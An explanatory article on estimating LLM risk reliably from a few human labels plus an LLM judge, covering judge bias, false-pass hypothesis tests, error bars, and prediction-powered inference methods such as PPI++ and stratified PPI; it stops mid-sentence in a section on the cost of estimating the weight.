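# Reliable LLM evaluation with few human labels and an LLM judge

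## What does an LLM evaluation estimate, and what do human labels and LLM judges supply?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt. To evaluate one, developers and auditors collect prompts, score the model's answers and average the scores. Human experts usually set the standard for the scores, but their time is expensive. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) cites CUAD, a collection of 510 annotated legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to produce. A second LLM, called an LLM judge, can do the scoring for almost nothing. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025) uses the word autoevaluation for estimating a model's performance with AI-made labels so that fewer human ones are needed.

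LLM judges make mistakes, and at the outset nobody knows how many or in which direction. So an evaluator often has a few hundred trustworthy human labels and thousands of unreliable ones from a judge. Statistical methods can combine the two while limiting the chance of approving a model that should fail.

### A decision about a compressed model

Park, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees*, start with a team that runs Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and wants a lighter version. Quantization shrinks the model by storing its internal numbers at lower precision, but it can make the model's answers worse. The team will accept a compressed version if it loses at most 10% in performance against the original on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The team needs to determine whether a particular compressed version meets this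 limit.

To answer, the team needs a score for each answer. The loss is a number between 0 and 1, where 1 is the worst. In this example it measures how far the compressed model falls short of the original on one question. A simple version sets the loss to 1 when the original answers correctly and the compressed model does not, and to 0 otherwise. (That version gives no credit for questions that only the compressed model gets right, so its average can overstate the net drop but never understate it.)

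The risk is the average loss over the whole population of prompts, R = E[ℓ(X, Y)], where X is a question, Y is the correct answer according to a human, ℓ is the loss, and E is the average. The target risk α, here 0.1, is the largest risk at which the compressed model is still acceptable. If R is at most α, the replacement may go ahead.

The team observes only the loss on the questions it tested, not R itself. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing evaluations, therefore treats every evaluation result as a noisy estimate of a population quantity. The population can be hypothetical. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), for example, treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from an infinite, unseen pool of similar questions.

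Some evaluators want only the score on a fixed list of questions. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call this benchmark accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST. They distinguish it from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider set of similar questions. The distinction can change a conclusion, because two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work. A team about to deploy a compressed model cares about questions it has not tested yet, so R concerns generalized accuracy. R still covers only questions like those in TriviaQA, which may not resemble what the team's users ask.

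### Two samples and two jobs for a judge

The team draws two samples from this population. It pays humans to supply the correct answers for n questions, and has only the judge for N further questions, usually many more. In one set-up, Park and colleagues use 150 human-labelled questions and five times as many scored only by the judge. The team also runs the judge on the n human-labelled questions, so it can compare the judge's loss with the human one on each.

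The term "LLM judge" covers two jobs, one of which is grading. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), the judge receives a question and a model's answer and returns a verdict of correct or incorrect. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge in the same way to certify that a model's failure rate is below a threshold.

The judge's other job is to write the reference answer. In the compressed-model example, the judge is a larger Llama model with 70 billion parameters. It receives only the question and writes an answer, and the evaluation scores the compressed model against that answer as if a human had written it. Einbinder, Ringel and Romano (2024) also use such machine-made labels, which they call "imputed labels", in *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference*.

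A grader can accept a bad answer or reject a good one, while a reference writer can get the question wrong, which makes a correct answer from the tested model look like a failure. If the tested model makes the same mistake as the reference writer, its wrong answer matches the reference and looks correct, which is plausible when both models come from the same family. Both jobs still produce a judge's loss between 0 and 1 for each answer, and the statistical methods need only that number, so a method built for reference writers also works for graders.

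### Bias, variance and correlation

If the team repeated its evaluation many times with fresh questions, bias would be the gap between the average result and the true risk R, and variance would measure how widely the results scatter around their average. The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is in the same units as the risk. The average human loss has no bias, because the human labels define R, but with few labels it has a large variance. The average judge loss over thousands of answers has hardly any variance, but its bias stays the same however many answers the judge scores.

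Park and colleagues illustrate this with a toy case. The true risk is 0.10, every loss is either 0 or 1, and the judge's loss matches the human one with a fixed probability, say 90%. Of 100 typical answers, 10 are failures, and the judge flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 9 of the 90 good answers, so its average loss is 0.18, a bias of +0.08. With 1,000 judge scores, the average has a standard deviation of only about 0.012 around that biased value. An average over 100 human labels varies more, with a standard deviation of 0.03, so it will often land near 0.07 or 0.13, but it is centered on the true risk.

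The same arithmetic for the three judges in the toy case gives these values:

| Agreement with the human loss | Average judge loss (true risk 0.10) | Bias | Correlation with the human loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.108 | +0.008 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.18 | +0.08 | 0.62 |
| 70% | 0.34 | +0.24 | 0.25 |

The judge's estimate of the failure rate is biased upward here because most answers are good, so the judge has more chances to flag a good answer than to miss a bad one. A lenient judge that misses failures biases the estimate downward, which is more dangerous for anyone deciding whether to deploy.

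Correlation measures how closely the judge's loss and the human loss rise and fall together across answers. It is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when they have a perfect positive linear relation. A constant error does not change it, so a judge whose loss is always 0.05 below the human loss has a correlation of 1 and a bias of −0.05. A high correlation therefore does not rule out bias, though researchers often report it as proof that a judge is sound. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated researchers who compare systems using raw judge scores. On ratings from 1 to 5, and for most measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that does not exist was highest when agreement was 0.80 to 0.90, which the usual scales label "almost perfect".

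Once human labels have removed the bias, the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels determines how much the judge adds. Arawjo estimates that at a squared correlation of 0.4, each human label is worth about one and a half labels without a judge, and advises against using a judge below 0.2. The 90% judge in the table has a squared correlation of almost exactly 0.4, while the 70% judge, at about 0.06, is close to useless. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a different method and finds a compatible result. Over some ranges of judge accuracy and true score, many bias-corrected judge scores give an estimate with less variance than a small human-only sample.

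So far we have treated human labels as the truth, but the estimate depends on whose labels they are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) used a single judge to score 1,600 machine-written summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had also rated. On average across four quality criteria, the judge's scores correlated 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated above 0.6 with those of the rest of their panel, so they weren't answering at random. The experts predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge did, so a weak judge doesn't explain the low correlation either. The two panels were measuring different things. An evaluator who hires crowdworkers may therefore be estimating a different risk from one who hires experts, and neither can use a statistical correction to work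 out which risk they wanted to estimate.

### Passing a model as a statistical test

Park and colleagues use a hypothesis test to decide whether the compressed model passes. The null hypothesis, which stands unless there is strong evidence against it, is that the model is unacceptable, meaning that its risk exceeds the target, R > α. Feng and colleagues write R ≥ α, which differs only when the risk equals the target exactly. The team passes the model only if it can reject the null hypothesis. A model that does not pass may still be good. Often the team had too few labels to show it.

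The test can go wrong in two ways. A false pass declares a model acceptable when its risk exceeds α; statisticians call this a type I error. A missed pass, or type II error, withholds approval from a model whose risk is within the target. The team chooses a limit δ on the probability of a false pass:

Pr(pass | R > α) ≤ δ.

In the compressed-model example, δ is 0.1. A procedure can meet this condition without being useful. A team that never passes a model has no false passes, and a team that ignores its data and passes models at random with probability 0.1 also meets the condition. Both procedures have low power, which is the probability of passing a model that deserves to pass. The first team's power is 0 and the second's is 0.1, however good the model is. Among methods that meet the condition, a better one has more power with the same human labels or, equivalently, needs fewer of them to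 pass a good model. A judge can improve only the power. It cannot make the limit on false passes any safer than human labels alone already make it.

Setting δ = 0.1 means that the test passes a bad model at most 10% of the time. This differs from the probability that a passed model is bad, which also depends on the mix of good and bad candidates. Suppose a test passes bad models exactly 10% of the time and good models 80% of the time (a power of 0.8). Given 50 bad and 50 good candidates, it passes 5 of the bad and 40 of the good, so about 11% of the passed models are bad. Given 90 bad and 10 good candidates, the same test with the same error rates passes 9 bad and 8 good, so more than half of the passed models are bad. Bowyer and colleagues point to the same confusion over confidence intervals. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the truth in 95% of repetitions, but people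 commonly read it as a 95% probability that the truth lies inside that particular interval.

### How strong is the guarantee?

If a team passes a model whenever its average loss is below α, it has no guarantee that the probability of a false pass is at most some chosen δ, because the average is only an estimate. This is true whether the losses come from human labels or an LLM judge.

An asymptotic guarantee holds in the limit as the number of labels grows without bound. Most textbook error bars have this kind of guarantee because they rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of a large enough sample approximately follows a normal distribution. The theorem does not specify how large the sample must be for a given dataset. Bowyer and colleagues tested these error bars in simulations where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval missed the true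 accuracy 7.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%. When a model answers every question correctly, even if there are only 20, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100% and leaves no room for the possibility that the model sometimes fails.

A finite-sample guarantee holds exactly at the number of labels the team has, whether 30 or 3,000. Einbinder and colleagues give one that holds for any data distribution and any judge, provided the samples are independent draws from the same population. But bounds that must hold for every distribution tend to be cautious, and with few labels a cautious test misses many good models.

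Papers do not always separate exact guarantees from asymptotic ones in the same way. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that a judge average corrected with human labels is unbiased at every sample size, but proves that the estimate is normally distributed only as the samples grow. Confidence intervals built on that normal distribution are therefore asymptotic. Feng and colleagues describe their error control as finite-sample, but their formula for the pass mark uses the normal distribution and estimated judge error rates, so it is an approximation at small sample sizes.

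Park and colleagues divide earlier work in the same way. They place Boyeau and colleagues' method among those that gain efficiency by giving up the finite-sample guarantee. They place Einbinder and colleagues' method among those that keep the guarantee but leave the number of labels saved unknown. Their own method aims for both efficiency and the guarantee, using a measure of evidence called an e-value. Their experiments on compressed models use 100 to 300 human labels, the range in which Bowyer and colleagues advise against relying on the central limit theorem.

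## Why can an average score pass a model that should fail?

The simplest rule passes a model whenever its average loss is no higher than the target risk. This rule can pass a model that should fail because the average over a few human labels can be low by chance, or because the judge's scores are biased.

### Luck in a small human-labelled sample

Take a model with a true risk of 0.12 and a target of 0.10, so the model should fail. Experts mark 100 of its answers as right or wrong. The number of errors they find follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of about 3.2. The model passes if they find 10 errors or fewer, and the chance of that is

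Pr(at most 10 errors) = Σₖ₌₀¹⁰ C(100, k) · 0.12ᵏ · 0.88¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.33.

So the rule passes this model about one time in three. The chance falls to about 16% with 300 labels and 3% with 1,000. But more labels hardly help against a model whose risk is only just above 0.10. Such a model passes 58% of the time with 100 labels and still 53% with 1,000, because its average is about equally likely to land on either side of the limit. The condition Pr(pass | R > α) ≤ δ covers every risk above the target, even a difference a team may not care about, such as 0.101 instead of 0.100, so the plain average can't meet it for any δ that a team would want to choose.

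Choosing among several candidates makes a false pass more likely. Suppose a team has five compressed versions, each with a risk of 0.12, and tests each on its own 100 questions. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.67⁵, or about 87%. With ten versions it is 98%, and the best of the ten will typically make only about 7 errors, so it looks comfortably safe. These chances are lower if all the versions answer the same questions, because their scores are then correlated, but they fall to one in three, the chance for a single version, only if the versions make identical mistakes. Checking the average after every label and stopping when it looks good also raises the chance of a false pass. A plain average doesn't correct for either problem, though statistical corrections exist for both.

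Park and colleagues searched compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the smallest one whose average loss was within the 10% limit, and repeated the search 500 times with 150 human labels each. Excluding outliers, the chosen model's true performance drop was above 10% at the upper end of the results. Searching for the smallest passing model tends to select versions near or beyond the limit, where a lucky sample decides whether they pass. The drop also exceeded 10% when they used the judge's average instead of the human one, and it grew as they weakened the judge by quantizing it.

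### What a judge's average measures

For a loss of 0 or 1, two rates describe a judge. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags an answer that is really a failure, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a good answer. A share R of the answers are failures and the judge flags a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − R are good and it flags a fraction FPR of those. Over many answers, its average loss therefore approaches

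TPR · R + FPR · (1 − R) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · R.

This equals R at every value of R only if the judge is perfect.

Suppose a model has a true risk of 0.15 and the limit is 0.12. The judge catches 60% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of good answers. In 1,000 typical answers, it flags 90 of the 150 failures and 17 of the 850 good answers. The judge's average score is therefore 0.107, and the model passes. This average stays at or below 0.12 for any true risk up to about 0.172, so the effective limit is about 17% rather than the intended 12%.

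Collecting more judge scores makes the model more likely to pass when it should fail. It passes about 73% of the time with 100 scores, about 91% with 1,000, and more than 99.99% with 10,000. The model fails only when random variation pulls its average score below the passing threshold, and extra scores reduce that variation. Collecting more human labels makes the same model less likely to pass, with the rate falling from about 25% with 100 labels to 0.4% with 1,000.

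The direction of the bias depends on the model as well as the judge. Missed failures lower the average and false flags raise it, and the two cancel when R = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For the judge above, that happens at a risk of about 0.048. Models below that risk look slightly worse than they are, and models above it look better. A judge that seems strict when a team tries it on a strong model can therefore be lenient on a weak one.

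*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* simulates a judge that catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones. The crossing point for this judge, where the share of answers it rejects equals the true risk, is a risk of 0.25. The simulation was run 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. At all but a few levels, a 95% confidence interval around the average of 1,000 judge scores almost never contained the true value. Someone who knew both rates could solve the formula for R, but estimating those rates also takes human labels.

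### How far real judges depart from the truth

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the bias on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger ones, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer, without seeing the letter that the model had finally chosen. The benchmark's answer key supplied the truth, in place of human labels. Converted from accuracy to risk, the results for Mistral Large as the judge are:

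| Subject | Tested model | True risk | Average judge loss | Wrong answers flagged (TPR) | Right answers flagged (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | Gemma 3 | 0.262 | 0.224 | 51% | 11% |
| Math | Qwen 2.5 | 0.265 | 0.178 | 57% | 5% |
| Biology | Gemma 3 | 0.234 | 0.301 | 35% | 25% |
| Biology | Qwen 2.5 | 0.282 | 0.174 | 40% | 1% |
| Law | Gemma 3 | 0.666 | 0.277 | 28% | 14% |
| Law | Qwen 2.5 | 0.692 | 0.302 | 34% | 16% |

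(The two rates come from a separate third of the questions, so they reproduce the judge's averages only roughly.)

Gemma 3 got two thirds of the law questions wrong, but the judge marked only a little over a quarter wrong. In math, the same judge's estimate of Gemma 3's error rate was off by less than 0.04. A team that had checked the judge on math and then trusted it on law would have badly underestimated the model's error rate in law.

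In the biology rows, a judge's error rates differ between the models it grades, so no single pair of rates can describe them. Mistral Large wrongly flagged 25% of Gemma 3's right answers but only 1% of Qwen's. Gemma 3 was the better model by about 5 points, yet Mistral Large put it almost 13 points behind, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 17 points. Gemma 4 31B, also acting as a judge, reversed the order too, with a gap of 11.5 points. In law, Mistral Large got the difference between the two models almost exactly right, but only because it understated both risks by about 0.39 and the errors cancelled. A correct ranking is therefore poor evidence that a judge's scores are near the truth, and whether a model passes depends on those scores.

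Some of this gap probably comes from the set-up. When a model reasons badly but picks the right letter, its answer is a success under the answer key but a failure under the judge's instructions. This could explain some of the false flags, but it can't explain the results in law, where the judge approved the reasoning behind most of the wrong answers.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* reports a similar result using human votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' responses and vote for the better one. When GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs, the raw win rates from its judgments were biased for all six models tested. The pattern was the same when Gemini-3-Flash, Claude-Haiku-4.5 or GPT-4.1 was the judge. The raw judgments could also rank the models differently from the human votes.

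### High agreement and rare failures

Judges do much better when they have a reference answer to compare against. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) used answers from 36 models on 15 tasks with clear right answers. The judge, Nemotron-Super-v1.5, saw the question, the model's answer and the reference. Eleven people labelled a random sample, and their 3,212 labels matched the judge's 97.5% of the time. Agreement ranged from 96.3% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, to 99.4% on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The paper attributes a third of the 80 disagreements to answers that could reasonably be marked either way, 19% to misreading by the human and 17% to misreading by the judge.

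Smaller judges varied more from task to task. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues measured how often they agreed with Nemotron's labels. Qwen-3 14B matched 99.1% of the labels on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and 80.9% on CoQA, where models answer questions about a passage by quoting the relevant words from it.

With 97.5% agreement, the judge's average can differ from the true risk by at most 0.025 in either direction. The difference equals the share of answers the judge wrongly flags minus the share it wrongly passes, and those two shares add up to the 2.5% disagreement rate. A bias of 0.025 may be tolerable when the risk limit is 0.10, but it is larger than a limit of 0.01.

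Suppose a model fails on 30 of 1,000 answers and the limit is a 1% failure rate. A judge that catches 5 of the 30 failures and never flags a good answer agrees with the human labels 97.5% of the time. But its estimated failure rate is 0.5%, so the model passes even though it fails three times as often as the limit allows. A judge that approved every answer would still reach 97% agreement. When failures are rare, nearly all the agreement comes from good answers, so a high agreement rate is weak evidence that the judge can recognize bad ones.

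The same study contains a real case of this, with the rare and common outcomes swapped. BLEURT, an older neural text-similarity metric, matched 85.3% of Nemotron's labels on AIME 2025 but only 15.1% on ARC-Easy, a set of easy science questions. The 36 models had answered about 14% of the AIME problems and 85% of the ARC-Easy questions correctly, so a grader that rejected almost every answer would have had similar agreement rates. On AIME alone, 85% might have looked respectable. To learn whether a judge can catch failures, an evaluator needs human labels on enough actual failures, and a few hundred random answers may contain only a handful.

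### Why the usual error bars don't fix this

A model that should fail can still pass even if we put an error bar on its average score and require the whole bar to lie below the limit. This requirement helps little when the scores come from a judge, because the bar is centered on the wrong value. An average of human labels is unbiased, but its error bar can be too short.

The usual error bar for a 0-or-1 loss is the average R̂ plus or minus a multiple of its estimated standard error, √(R̂(1 − R̂)/n), with the multiple taken from the normal distribution. With few labels and few errors, the normal distribution fits poorly because the true distribution of the average is skewed and discrete. The standard error also depends on R̂, so a sample that happens to contain few errors produces both a low average and a short error bar, and both make a bad model more likely to pass.

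The effect on a pass decision is easy to calculate. Suppose a team allows a false-pass probability of 10% and passes a model if R̂ plus 1.28 standard errors is below the target. A model whose risk is just above the target then passes this often:

| Target risk | Human labels | Most errors allowed | Chance of a false pass (intended: 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30 | 1 | 18% |
| 0.10 | 100 | 6 | 12% |
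| 0.10 | 300 | 23 | 10% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1 | 20% |

With 300 labels, the problem nearly disappears at a target of 0.10, but at 0.01 the error rate is still double the intended one. The error rate depends more on the number of failures in the sample than on the number of labels.

Bowyer and colleagues studied such intervals on a larger scale. They drew 100 true accuracies evenly between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 evaluations of each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They repeated this set of 80,000 evaluations five times. The 7.5% miss rate they found at 100 questions is an average over all the accuracies, so it can hide larger errors near 0 and 1, the range that matters to a team checking for rare failures.

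The bootstrap did not help. This method draws many new samples from the observed data and uses the spread of their averages as the error bar. Even with 10,000 resamples, its intervals missed the true value too often. If the original sample contains no errors, neither does any resample, so the bootstrap interval shrinks to a single point, as the usual one does. Bowyer and colleagues saw this happen for some models on real benchmarks with 15 and 20 questions.

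Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage. A model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated questions. A standard adjustment widens the error bars to account for this, but in the simulations with few questions, the adjusted bars were still too narrow.

Two alternatives did well on independent questions. The Wilson interval calculates the standard error at each candidate value of the risk instead of at the observed average, so it has some width even when a sample contains no errors. Bayesian intervals, which start from a prior distribution over the accuracy and update it with the data, also came close to their stated coverage, but the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform prior that the method assumed, which favored them. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that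 distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. Neither method guarantees a limit on false passes for each model. With 100 labels, a target of 0.10 and δ = 0.1, a one-sided Wilson bound allows 6 errors, and a model just over the target passes 12% of the time.

For losses of 0 or 1, a team can get an exact guarantee from the binomial distribution, which is how the Clopper-Pearson interval works. In this example, the exact rule allows at most 5 errors, and the chance of a false pass is at most 5.8%. But the rule is cautious, so a good model with a risk of 0.07 passes only 29% of the time.

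## How can a few human labels correct a judge's bias?

The judge's average is less noisy than the human average, but it is biased and the human average is not. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name (PPI) that combines the two. PPI uses the human labels to measure how far off the judge is, then shifts the judge's average by that amount.

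### Adding the average gap

For each of the n human-labelled answers, the team has the human loss ℓᵢ and the judge's loss fᵢ. For each of the N other answers it has only the judge's loss, f′ⱼ. The PPI estimate of the risk is the judge's average on the large sample plus the average gap between human and judge on the labelled sample:

R̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ f′ⱼ + (1/n) Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − fᵢ).

In the toy case, the judge agrees with the human loss 90% of the time, the true risk is 0.10, and the judge's average over a large sample is 0.18. If the team's 100 human-labelled answers happen to contain only 7 failures, human labels alone give an estimate of 0.07. If the judge flags 6 of those failures and 9 of the 93 good answers, its average on this sample is 0.15. The gap is 0.07 − 0.15 = −0.08, and the PPI estimate is 0.18 − 0.08 = 0.10. The judge flags 15% of the labelled answers but 18% of the large sample, which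 suggests that the labelled answers are better than usual, and PPI adds this three-point difference to the human-only estimate.

The estimate is unbiased for any judge. The proof takes the average of each part, writing E[f] for the judge's average loss over the whole population:

E[R̂] = E[f] + (E[ℓ] − E[f])
= E[ℓ] = R.

The judge's average cancels out, so even a judge that gave random scores would leave the estimate unbiased. The proof requires that both samples come from the same population and that the judge does not depend on the labelled answers. If a team rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the team's 100 human labels, the gap between the judge's and humans' scores will look smaller on those answers than it is elsewhere, and the correction will be too small.

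### When the correction adds noise

The two parts of the estimate use separate samples, so their variances add:

Var(R̂) = Var(f)/N + Var(ℓ − f)/n.

The variance of the human-only average is Var(ℓ)/n. When N is large, the first term of PPI's variance is close to zero, so PPI is more precise than the human-only average if the gap ℓ − f varies less from answer to answer than the human loss does. A constant bias adds nothing to the gap's variance. If a judge's loss is always 0.05 too low, the gap is the same on every answer, so a single human label would be enough to correct it.

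Erratic mistakes are costly, because

Var(ℓ − f) = Var(ℓ) + Var(f) − 2 Cov(ℓ, f),

where the covariance, Cov(ℓ, f), measures how far the two losses move together. If Var(f) is more than twice the covariance, the gap varies more than the human loss and PPI makes the estimate worse. This happens with the 90% judge, for which Var(ℓ) is 0.090 and Var(ℓ − f) is 0.094. Suppose another sample of 100 contains exactly 10 failures, so that the human average is right. The judge catches 9 of them but, by chance, wrongly flags 13 good answers instead of the expected 9. Its average on the sample is 0.22, and PPI turns a correct estimate of 0.10 into 0.06.

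### Choosing how much to rely on the judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by scaling the correction. Their estimate starts from the human average and adds a fraction ρ, the reliance weight, of the difference between the judge's two averages:

R̂(ρ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + ρ · [ (1/N) Σⱼ f′ⱼ − (1/n) Σᵢ fᵢ ].

(Most papers write λ for this weight.) Setting ρ = 0 leaves the human labels alone, and ρ = 1 gives the original PPI estimate. The difference in brackets is zero on average, so the estimate is unbiased at any weight that the team fixes in advance. Only the variance depends on ρ:

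Var(R̂(ρ)) = Var(ℓ)/n − 2ρ · Cov(ℓ, f)/n + ρ² · Var(f) · (1/n + 1/N).

This is a parabola in ρ. Its slope is zero where ρ · Var(f) · (1/n + 1/N) = Cov(ℓ, f)/n, and multiplying both sides by n gives the best weight:

ρ* = Cov(ℓ, f) / [ (1 + n/N) · Var(f) ].

The weight grows with the covariance and shrinks when the judge's scores are noisy. The factor 1 + n/N lowers it a little further because the judge's average on the large sample is itself only an estimate. Substituting ρ* back into the variance gives

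Var(R̂(ρ*)) = (Var(ℓ)/n) · [ 1 − c²/(1 + n/N) ],

where c is the correlation between the judge's loss and the human loss. This is why the squared correlation determines how much a judge adds once human labels have removed its bias.

The formulas give the values below for the three judges in the toy case, with 100 human labels and 1,000 answers scored only by the judge. The human-only average has a standard deviation of 0.030.

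| Agreement with the human loss | Standard deviation with full PPI (ρ = 1) | Best weight ρ* | Standard deviation at the best weight | Human labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.014 | 0.83 | 0.013 | about 540 |
| 90% | 0.033 | 0.44 | 0.024 | 155 |
| 70% | 0.051 | 0.15 | 0.029 | 106 |

Full PPI is worse than human labels alone for two of these judges, including one that is right 90% of the time. At the best weight, all three judges help, though the 70% judge adds the equivalent of only six human labels. Because the variance is a parabola in the weight, any weight between 0 and twice the best weight (2ρ*) beats human labels alone. For the 90% judge, that range ends at 0.89, slightly below the weight of 1 that full PPI uses.

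The best weight can also be below 0 or above 1. It is negative if the judge tends to give higher losses to good answers than to bad ones. For a simple average, PPI++ can use a weight outside this range unchanged, although Boyeau and colleagues keep theirs between 0 and 1.

In practice the team doesn't know the covariance, so PPI++ estimates it from the n human-labelled answers, estimates Var(f) from all n + N judge scores, and puts both estimates into the formula for ρ*. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this step power tuning.

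### Older versions of the idea

Survey statisticians have long faced the same problem, because they can question only a few people but have easily obtained information about everyone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the PPI estimate of an average is the same as the difference estimator in survey statistics, and that PPI++ matches the generalized regression estimator, which dates from the 1970s. Researchers who run simulations use a similar method called control variates, in which they subtract a quantity that is correlated with the one they want and whose average they already know.

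Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018) applied control variates to language evaluation in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*. They used metrics such as ROUGE, which counts the words that an answer shares with a reference text, instead of an LLM judge. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and estimated the weight from the data much as PPI++ does. They proved that, for a given correlation and given variances, no other unbiased estimate has a lower worst-case variance. But the method reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7–13%.

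The metrics were too weak to do better. On question answering, ROUGE ranked systems in roughly the same order as people did, but its correlation with human judgments of one system's individual answers was only 0.31. The variance formula uses the square of this correlation, which is about 0.1, so ROUGE would save only about 10% of the labels even if annotators were perfectly consistent, and less if they disagreed with one another. A judge that ranks models well may therefore be of little use for estimating one model's risk.

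### Results on model evaluations

Boyeau and colleagues applied PPI and PPI++ to three evaluations and reported the effective sample size, which is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. They averaged their results over 250 random splits of the data into labelled and unlabelled parts.

In the test closest to LLM evaluation, they took 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering 20 language models. GPT-4o-mini judged which response in each comparison was more useful. They then estimated each model's strength from a few human votes and all of the judge's votes. PPI++ raised the effective sample size by 20–25% with this judge, and by 20–35% across the other judges they tried. They also estimated the accuracy of five image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, using each classifier's own confidence in place of a judge. The effective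 sample size rose by about 50%, and PPI and PPI++ did almost equally well.

The weight mattered more in the third evaluation, which compared models that predict how mutations affect a protein. Full PPI did worse than laboratory measurements alone, while PPI++ raised the effective sample size by about 50%. Boyeau and colleagues found that with 500 measurements, PPI++ did at least as well as the measurements alone, even when the predictions used in place of a judge were very poor.

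A single weight can still waste information if the judge is better on some answers than on others. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the answers into groups, computes a PPI++ estimate for each group with its own weight, then averages the estimates in proportion to the groups' shares of the population. In simulations with two groups, stratifying made no difference when the judge erred in the same way in both. When the judge's bias differed between the groups, ordinary PPI++ was barely better than human labels alone, and the stratified version was much better.

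In tests on real data, the stratified method divided examples into ten groups by the judge's scores. It assigned more human labels to groups where the gap between human and judge was expected to vary most, based on the judge's stated confidence. One test used Seahorse, a set of machine-written summaries in several languages, to estimate how often one system's summaries were fully supported by the source document. With 300 human ratings, the stratified estimate was about as precise as an average of 600 human ratings without a judge.

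Much of that gain may come from the grouping itself. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared PPI-style corrections with a simpler method. The simpler method sorts answers into bins by judge score, has humans label a random sample from each bin in proportion to its size, and averages the human labels, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. It uses the judge's scores only to sort the answers. The tests covered three sets of human preferences between responses, with Mistral and Qwen models as judges, and 19 question-answering systems. Humans had already labelled every answer, but each method saw only a quarter of the labels in each set.

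Without bins, a fitted correction reduced the mean squared error, which combines variance and bias, by 5–38% across the eight preference tests. With ten bins, even the best possible linear correction, which Liu and colleagues computed using every human label, reduced it by only another 1–5% across all the tests. A correction fitted separately in each bin, using only the labels a team would have, increased the error by 3–9% in the preference tests. A team that can choose which answers to label can therefore get most of the benefit without estimating a weight.

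The number of bins has to suit the number of labels. One preference dataset already had four task groups, so using ten bins per group made 40 strata. With 100 labels, 30 of those strata received only two labels each. Using five bins per group gave a smaller error. These tests measured accuracy on a fixed set of answers, not the chance of a false pass in a wider population.

### The cost of estimating the weight

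The abstract of *PPI++* says its intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data", but Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this only asymptotically. With few labels, the estimated weight can be far from ρ*, and this error adds noise to the estimate. Mani and colleagues calculated how much noise it adds.

Their simplest result is for losses that follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution, with a judge-only sample so large that its average is effectively known. The variance of PPI++ is then the human-only variance multiplied by

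1 + 1/(n − 1) − c² · (n − 2)/(n − 1).

The second term is the variance added by estimating the weight, and the third is the variance removed by using the judge. The judge reduces the variance overall only if the correlation c is above 1/√(n − 2), which is about 0.14 with 50 labels. Below that, the team would do better to ignore the judge. But even a judge with a correlation of zero increases the variance by only 2% with 50 labels and 0.2% with 500. This may be why Boyeau and colleagues saw no harm from poor predictions in their test with 500 measurements.

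A more serious problem comes from using the same labels twice, once to choose the weight and again to estimate the risk. Suppose the labelled sample contains more failures than usual. The judge flags more answers than usual too, so the correction rightly pulls the estimate down. But the extra failures also raise the estimated covariance and with it the weight, so the pull is too strong. When the sample contains too few failures, the correction should push the estimate up, but the weight is now too small. Both errors make the estimated risk too low on average. For judge losses of 0 or 1, the bias formula of Mani and colleagues becomes

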